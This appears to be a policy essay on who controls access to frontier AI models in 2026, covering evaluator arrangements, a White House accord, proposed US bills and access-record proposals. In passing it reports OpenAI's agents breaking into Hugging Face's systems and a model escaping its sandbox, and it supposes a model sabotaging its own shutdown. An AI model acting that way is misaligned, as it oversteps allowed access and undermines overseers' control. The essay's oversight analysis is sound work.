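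Critics say this isn't the employee-level access that Altman promised. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts them. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but thinks it falls clearly short of the pledge. That seems fair, since an employee who could talk only to approved colleagues would not learn much about how the company works.

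Evaluators have already seen how much they depend on a company's goodwill. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the break-in, but spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They praised the access they eventually got and stood by their findings, but acknowledged that fear of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in had influenced what they wrote and redacted.

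Staff may also hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, the dismissals give employees a reason to keep quiet if they know that an executive has unusual access to a model.

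### Whether evaluators will look at access

None of the OpenAI assessments that ITPro describes reviews who may use which model. Apollo's comes closest because it will examine internal deployment, but its four questions all concern whether a model subverts its controls and whether anyone could detect it. Apollo might learn who was using a model when it misbehaved, but its announced tasks do not include assessing whether that person should have had access.

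METR is better placed at Anthropic. Its team sees roughly the same systems as the risk assessment staff, and Anthropic cannot veto its findings on the company's practices. If METR thought that too many or too few people could use a model without safeguards, it could probably publish that. Access outside the company is harder to examine, because METR cannot see customer data. Reuters does not say whether that includes customers' names as well as their prompts. If it does, METR could not check why the American hospital group got Mythos and the British bank did not.

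The evaluators report to the company and, through their publications, to everyone else, including the government. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors whom regulators place in the largest banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. However, METR works at Anthropic by invitation, whereas bank inspectors work for a public authority with legal powers and the bank cannot remove them.

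### The White House Accord

On 29 September, eleven days after Anthropic announced its arrangement with Accenture, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and OpenAI's president signed a short agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI.) The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four things:

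1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment;
2. an internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

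In the Accord's first commitment, "access" refers to what models do. Companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". The clause would cover the model that escaped OpenAI's sandbox, but not an executive who gave himself a version without safeguards. A company could include rules on who may use a model in its internal controls, and the auditor would then have to test them, but it could also leave them out and still comply with the Accord.

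The company also decides how independent the auditor is. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement does not establish a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. The reports go to the board committee, and none of the four commitments requires the company to send them to an official. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and Trump described it as morally binding.

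Still, a board committee could usefully ask management who can use the strongest model and who approved that access. A chief executive would find it harder to refuse the committee than to refuse a journalist. The public doesn't know whether any board has asked these questions.

On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on dates, which CNA reports:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a process for putting its internal controls in place.
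- By 31 January 2027, each company has minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then to review compliance.

The auditor may therefore start work a month before the standards exist, and the committee may review compliance with standards that are only days old. This is tolerable for a first round, but the January reviews are unlikely to reveal much.

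### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its report is due in 120 days, on about 1 February 2027, the day after the companies' January deadline. The report will cover the risks and opportunities of AI and how the government handles disclosures of security breaches, according to Riley (2026), in *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar*. The task force will then recommend how agencies can respond better with their existing powers. Under its charter, it must also prevent overregulation.

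Several members already have a part in decisions about access. Andrew Ferguson, one of the three vice chairs, heads the FTC, which is investigating the AI companies. Another vice chair, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Pete Hegseth and Scott Bessent are also due to serve. They know the subject well, but Anthropic might doubt it would get a neutral hearing.

Clayton's priority is incident reporting. MeriTalk (2026) reports that he is considering making it mandatory, partly because Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during tests. "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat," he said. A mandatory report might have to identify who was running the agents when something went wrong. It would not cover an employee who had improper access to a model but caused no incident.

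### What companies have to tell the government

Nothing in the evaluators' agreements, the Accord or the task force's announced mandate requires a company to tell the government who can use its models, inside or outside the company. The agreements are private contracts, the Accord is voluntary, and the task force can so far only make recommendations.

The FTC could still ask about internal access in an order for information, and the EU's AI Office could ask about it when checking a provider's compliance. A lawsuit may reveal this information sooner. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over what he called a "loss of control" in 80 incidents, including the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro. If the case reaches the stage where the parties exchange evidence, he could seek records of who was running the agents and who had approved it. He would get them long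 after the events, and only for the incidents in dispute.

Reporting to the Super Intelligence Force would be quicker, but it would not satisfy Davidson and colleagues, who count heads of state among the people most likely to misuse exclusive access. The task force answers to the president and his chief of staff. Its reported members come from the executive branch, apart from two outside advisers, including David Sacks. Davidson and colleagues wanted the reports to go to a group including legislators from every major party, but no member of Congress is on the task force.

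## Proposals for recording and reviewing access decisions

The US government once required AI companies to report who held their models. In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require regular reports from companies developing very large models. Toh and Jain note that the threshold was 10²⁶ operations, the same figure California later chose. Companies had to report on their training runs and safety tests, who owned and possessed each model's weights, and how they protected those weights.

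A customer can have access to a model without possessing its weights. If the order had still been in force in 2026, Anthropic would have listed itself, and perhaps the cloud companies that run Claude on their own servers, as holding the weights of Mythos. It would not have listed the American hospital group or the British bank from the first section, because customers only send requests to the model. The reports would have shown more about deals between companies, such as a licence that lets a partner run its own copy of a developer's model.

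In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce finalized the rule.

An earlier Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreigners who rented computing from them, and to report any who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. This rule was also unfinished when Biden left office. Trump revoked the order behind the training reports, but not the order behind the identity checks, which he had signed in January 2021.

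The checks probably wouldn't have covered someone who only used Claude. But a similar rule for models might have helped in June 2026, when Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones. That rule would have identified a foreign firm that opened an account, but not a foreign employee of an American firm.

Both efforts depended on a president's continued interest. Later proposals are meant to have a firmer basis in the companies' own practice, an outside body or a statute.

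### A register of decisions

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a laboratory to write a record of each consequential decision before acting on it. The record states who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Later the laboratory adds what happened. Only the supervisor learns the challengers' names, so that a junior employee can object safely. If someone overrides a warning, the record names that person.

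The paper is mainly about training and releasing models, but the register would also work for access decisions. Suppose an analyst at a provider thinks the British bank qualifies and an executive turns it down. The register would preserve the analyst's argument and the executive's reply, so a reviewer could compare them. Without it, the reviewer would have to rely on what the two remembered months later.

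According to the paper, a review should judge how the laboratory made its decision rather than the outcome, since a reasonable decision can end badly. The paper gives the example of surgeons who keep their death rates down by refusing the sickest patients. A provider that had to answer only for misuse by customers it admitted would be similarly tempted to protect itself by refusing every doubtful applicant. The register therefore has to include refusals.

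The paper also proposes an entry for every AI agent, with a named owner, a stated purpose, the minimum permissions and an expiry date. The concern is agents that keep running after the person who set them up has moved on. An automated identity check like OpenAI's could also have a named owner, so that the support staff who cannot override it would have someone to ask.

The main attraction of such a register is that a laboratory could start one alone, without a contract or a law. The evidence that it would work is thin. The authors collect fifty older mechanisms, from the jury to the flight recorder, but concede that these are "principles, not proof". Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for this kind of decision review.

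### Tiers run by regulators

Toh and Jain propose that regulators or a standards body decide how widely each AI system may spread. Their first tier covers deliberately limited systems for learning, which anyone may use anonymously. The second covers research and business systems, with identity checks that tighten as capability rises. The third covers frontier systems, which are open only to vetted organisations, with full logging and no public weights.

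A system's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the domain where people use it, and its purpose and demonstrated safety. Each of these four factors indicates a tier, and the highest one applies. A weak model that controls a power grid could therefore be in the third tier.

The authors also express the limit on access mathematically. Let X be the breadth of access, from 0 for none to 1 for anonymous public download. C, A and D stand for capability, autonomy and the consequences in the domain, and S for purpose and demonstrated safety. The permitted breadth is then

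B(C, A, D, S) = the largest X for which R(C, A, D, K(X, S)) ≤ R_max

R is the expected risk, R_max is the most risk the regulator will tolerate, and K is the strength of the controls that remain once people have access. Wider access weakens K, which raises R. The regulator widens access until R reaches R_max.

The formula clarifies the idea, but the paper does not specify R or measure any of its inputs. The formula also seems to omit a risk that matters for Mythos. In the formula, narrowing access can only reduce risk, but a bank without the model may leave flaws unfixed that an attacker later exploits. A regulator who followed the formula literally would count the risk of giving the bank access but not the risk of denying it.

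Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, and tests of that model's hacking ability would presumably put it in the scheme's third tier. Under the scheme, a modest purpose cannot lower the tier set by a model's capabilities. Read strictly, this would take Fable 5 off general sale. A regulator could avoid that result by testing the model and its safeguards together as one system, but Amazon's researchers found a way round Fable's safeguards within days.

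Tiers also do little to help decide individual cases. The hospital group and the bank would both apply for a third-tier system, and the paper does not explain how to vet either of them. The tiers would, however, stop companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI from classifying similar models differently.

### Bodies that would write the criteria

A more modest change would have the provider keep handling applications but let an outside body write the criteria. Before the next release like Glasswing, this body would publish its criteria for who qualifies as a defender, and the provider would have to justify its choices by them. The hard part is agreeing on the criteria. To an American company, the obvious defenders are the firms whose software its customers use, while people in a small European country might prefer their national cybersecurity agency. A body in Washington would be more accountable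 than Anthropic, but mainly to Americans.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) applies this approach to the trusted partners under Executive Order 14409. It recommends that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria based on an organisation's function, after consulting the NSA and CISA. It also recommends that outside experts check the government's assessments of models because, on its interpretation, the order lets the NSA director both set and apply the standard.

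The proposed experts come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres have secure buildings and cleared staff, and they do not depend on money from AI developers. But they do depend on the government, in several cases on the Pentagon. Anthropic, which is fighting the Pentagon in court, might not consider a Pentagon contractor neutral. The centres would still be useful for catching technical errors, which is most of what the Federation wants from them.

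In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed an industry standards body under government supervision. The American securities industry already has a similar body, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation funded by the brokerage firms it regulates. FINRA writes rules for these firms, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, must approve most of those rules. If FINRA refuses a firm membership, the firm can ask the Commission to review the refusal.

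A right like that would suit access to AI models well. An applicant would first go to people who understand the technology, and could then appeal to a public authority that had not made the decision. But competing AI companies that jointly decide whom to supply could easily break antitrust law, so Congress would probably have to authorise the arrangement and limit it. The members would also have a stake in each other's disputes. When OpenAI wanted to cut off Cursor, for example, Anthropic was competing for Cursor's business and would have had a conflict of interest in judging the case.

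### Three federal bills

Three texts from the U.S. House of Representatives deal with access, each in a limited way. The broadest is Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan's discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, by the same members, turns one part of that draft into a bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. The third text, by Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, is about shutting systems down.

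| Text | Status | Clauses that reach access | Who would learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of 2 June 2026 | Report on intended use and general restrictions | The public |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | The same report; emergency orders about particular users, uses or channels | The public, or at first only Commerce for a confidential release; Congress within three days of an order |
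| AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced on 23 July 2026 | Ability to suspend an account or user; emergency orders | Affected users, where practicable; Congress, with no deadline |

Bills that do not pass in the next few weeks will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

California asks developers to publish general restrictions "on uses" of a model, while the two texts by Obernolte and Trahan would have them publish general restrictions "with respect to such model". That wording easily covers a rule that only vetted organisations may have the model. If the wording becomes law, Anthropic would have to state publicly that Mythos is a restricted release, and perhaps publish its general grounds for choosing users.

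The draft would also give CAISI a basis in law and $100 million a year for three years, about ten times its present budget. Officials would need a company's consent to publish information it voluntarily gives CAISI, and no government could use that information to regulate the company. This would encourage companies to share information, but if access records that a provider voluntarily sent CAISI showed it was favouring its investors, no regulator could act on them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that the draft could also override the three state laws on frontier developers.

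The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) improves on the draft in some details. A developer could not knowingly give a false impression of any subject in its report, including the restrictions, whereas the draft prohibits false statements only about catastrophic risk. Developers would also send Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they publish with redactions. They could delay publishing the report on a release that is confidential for security reasons, but only if Commerce receives the report by the day of the release. Under that rule, Commerce would probably have learned about Mythos in spring 2026 when the first partners began using it for their own work, weeks before Anthropic's announcement.

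Section 8 of the bill reaches individual customers. The Secretary of Commerce could restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could aim the order at particular people, uses or means of access. The June export controls are a useful test of how this would work. If Howard Lutnick had issued a provisional order under section 8 on 12 June:

- He would normally have had to give Anthropic notice, a chance to fix the problem and a hearing first, or explain in writing why the danger was too urgent.
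- Four congressional committees would have had a copy by 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the actual letter.
- Anthropic would have had until 22 June to ask for an expedited hearing, with a decision due within 30 days of its request. The government would have had to show its evidence and prove its case.
- The order could have lasted up to 45 days, and a final order would have needed renewal every 90 days.

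The bill's process is much better than what happened. But the actual controls lasted 18 days, so a provisional order could have covered the whole episode. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish provisional orders, and no court could review one before a final order, except on a constitutional claim. The bill also gives a hearing only to the developer, so a customer like Legion LegalTech, which had built its product on Fable 5, would not have had one.

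Section 8 would also become the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That should stop agencies from choosing whichever power is most convenient. However, an official could still rely on another ground, as Lutnick did when he cited foreign military intelligence in his letter. The clause might also cover informal requests such as the one to hold back GPT-5.6, but the main remedy is that the government cannot enforce the restriction, and OpenAI could already have refused that request.

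The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill, would require large providers to be able to suspend any account, user or pattern of use that they or the Secretary of Homeland Security considered a risk. After a serious incident, such as a model sabotaging its own shutdown, the Secretary could order a suspension in proportion to the danger. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as protection against catastrophic harm, but a suspended customer might experience it simply as losing access.

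The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail, though the company could still go to a federal appeals court. The bill requires providers to tell users about an order where practicable, but gives users no way to appeal it.

Neither the two introduced bills nor the draft's transparency clause requires a provider to record whom it accepts and whom it refuses. Such a record could be quite short.

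### An illustration: one application on record

The following record is invented. A British bank has applied to an American provider for a restricted model that finds software flaws. The provider has put off its decision.

| Field | Entry | Regulator sees | Legislative committee sees | Public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant | A named British bank, applied 3 August | Name and evidence | Name | Counts by sector and region |
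| Decision-maker | Head of cyber access, deferred 24 August; an analyst had advised admission | Both names | Name of the decision-maker | Executive responsible for the programme |
| Criterion | Runs widely used payment software: met. Security requirements: met | Findings and supporting files | Findings | Criteria and pass rates |
| Permitted uses | If admitted, the bank's own systems only | Full terms | Terms without prices | General terms |
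| Government requests | On 20 August an official asked for no new foreign members before October | Official, date and wording | Official, date and wording | Number of requests by department, after six months |
| Expiry | Deferral ends 24 November; a decision is then due | Date | Date | Typical waiting time |
| Appeal | Bank appealed on 1 September to a reviewer uninvolved in the deferral | Full file | Outcome and reasons | Number of appeals and how many succeeded |

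The regulator could use the files to check whether the provider applied its criteria honestly. It might find that an American bank submitted the same evidence and got access in a week, or that the provider had accepted a forged certificate. The regulator would mainly compare files, because a single file rarely proves much.

The committee would look for political favouritism. In this example, the bank met both criteria and the deferral came four days after an official's request, so members could ask the official for an explanation. They would also need the names to check that neither party's allies were getting preference.

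Suppose 20 American and 20 foreign banks applied, all met the criteria, and the provider admitted 18 of the American banks but only 2 of the foreign ones. The published counts would show the public this difference but not the reason for it. The committee might find that the provider cited the same US government request in 15 of the 18 foreign refusals, and the regulator could examine the other three.

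If only one British bank has applied, a count for "banks, United Kingdom" would identify it, so the provider would have to combine categories until each contained several applicants.

### Leaks and false entries

Copying applicants' names from the provider's systems into a government database would create a second place from which they could be stolen. The full record could instead stay with the provider, and officials could read it there. The FRONTIER Act already lets developers ask the auditors of their safety frameworks to work on the premises without copying material or taking notes.

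The provider could then edit an entry before the officials arrive. A daily cryptographic hash of the record, like those Anthropic published for unrepaired software flaws, would let the regulator detect changes without holding the names it contains.

Commercial secrecy is easier to protect, because the record need not include prices and competitors would see only the published counts. A hospital might still object to officials knowing that it wanted to look for flaws in its own systems. Its sector regulator probably should know that, though the hospital could fairly insist that the information not be used as evidence of negligence.

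A record can also be false or incomplete from the start, even if nobody alters it later. A lazy or dishonest provider could write "security requirements not met" on every refusal, or telephone weak candidates and persuade them not to apply. Giving applicants a copy of their own entry would expose many of the false reasons. A bank, for example, would know whether it had sent a certificate that the provider calls missing. Creating the entry when an application arrives would prevent some requests from disappearing, but would still miss candidates who were persuaded not to apply. Most organisations left out of Glasswing in April 2026 would have had no entry because they could not apply, so a public way to apply has to come before the record.

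### Large companies, small applicants and open weights

Rosenbacke and colleagues expect large companies to afford oversight most easily, and think the companies being overseen should have no part in writing the rules. They would pay supervisors from a shared fund, so that no laboratory could punish its supervisor by withholding payment. That would help, although the best-qualified supervisors will often have worked at a laboratory or hope to. The FRONTIER Act would license independent assessors and test their independence, but it would protect them from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. A developer could still look for a lenient assessor among the licence holders.

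The main burden on small applicants is gathering evidence. A rural hospital may have nobody who can document its security, and it would have to do the same work for each provider. The providers could accept a common certificate, issued once by a body the hospital already deals with. But a mistaken refusal would then shut the hospital out everywhere, so the issuing body would need to offer a quick appeal. Limiting records to restricted models would also help, since nobody needs a file on each customer of an ordinary chatbot.

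Open-weight models have no list of users to inspect. A developer could record who decided to publish the weights, what tests were done first and who objected, but after publication there are no decisions about individual users' access to record. Toh and Jain add that tests of the original model reveal little about later versions. They admit that weights leak and that some developers will publish regardless.

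Large hosting companies are a partial exception. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a company that operates a powerful system for others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, even if someone else trained the model. A cloud company running an open model might therefore have to suspend a customer, but the customer could download the weights and run the model elsewhere. Because customers have this option, access records become less useful as good open models approach the abilities of the restricted ones. The records would still show who had the better model during the months before the open models caught up.

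### A government that misuses the record

The most serious objection is that officials could use the record to practise the favouritism it is meant to expose. They could see which companies are waiting for a model and so need the administration's help. They could then press the provider to give the administration's supporters access, or find out which newspaper or advocacy group has asked for help with its security. The Defense Production Act reports of 2023 had a mild form of this weakness, because they went to one department of the executive branch.

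Having several people read the records is safer than relying on one. The provider could send the committee's version directly to the senior members of both parties, without passing it through the department whose requests it lists. The system could log the official's name and reason each time a file is opened. State attorneys general could also be readers, since the FRONTIER Act lets them opt in to certain confidential reports and sue over violations. They come from both parties and do not work for the president. Adding readers also increases the risk of a leak, so state officials should probably get the findings and the government requests but not the names of applicants.

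Companies are least likely to voluntarily fill in the field for government requests. Anthropic and OpenAI both need the goodwill of the officials who make the requests, and would gain little by embarrassing them. A law should therefore require officials to log their own requests, so that the committee can compare the two accounts. Trump could veto a separate bill, but Congress could attach the requirement to the agencies' budgets, since a president is more reluctant to veto funding for his own departments. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a similar condition for military AI programmes.
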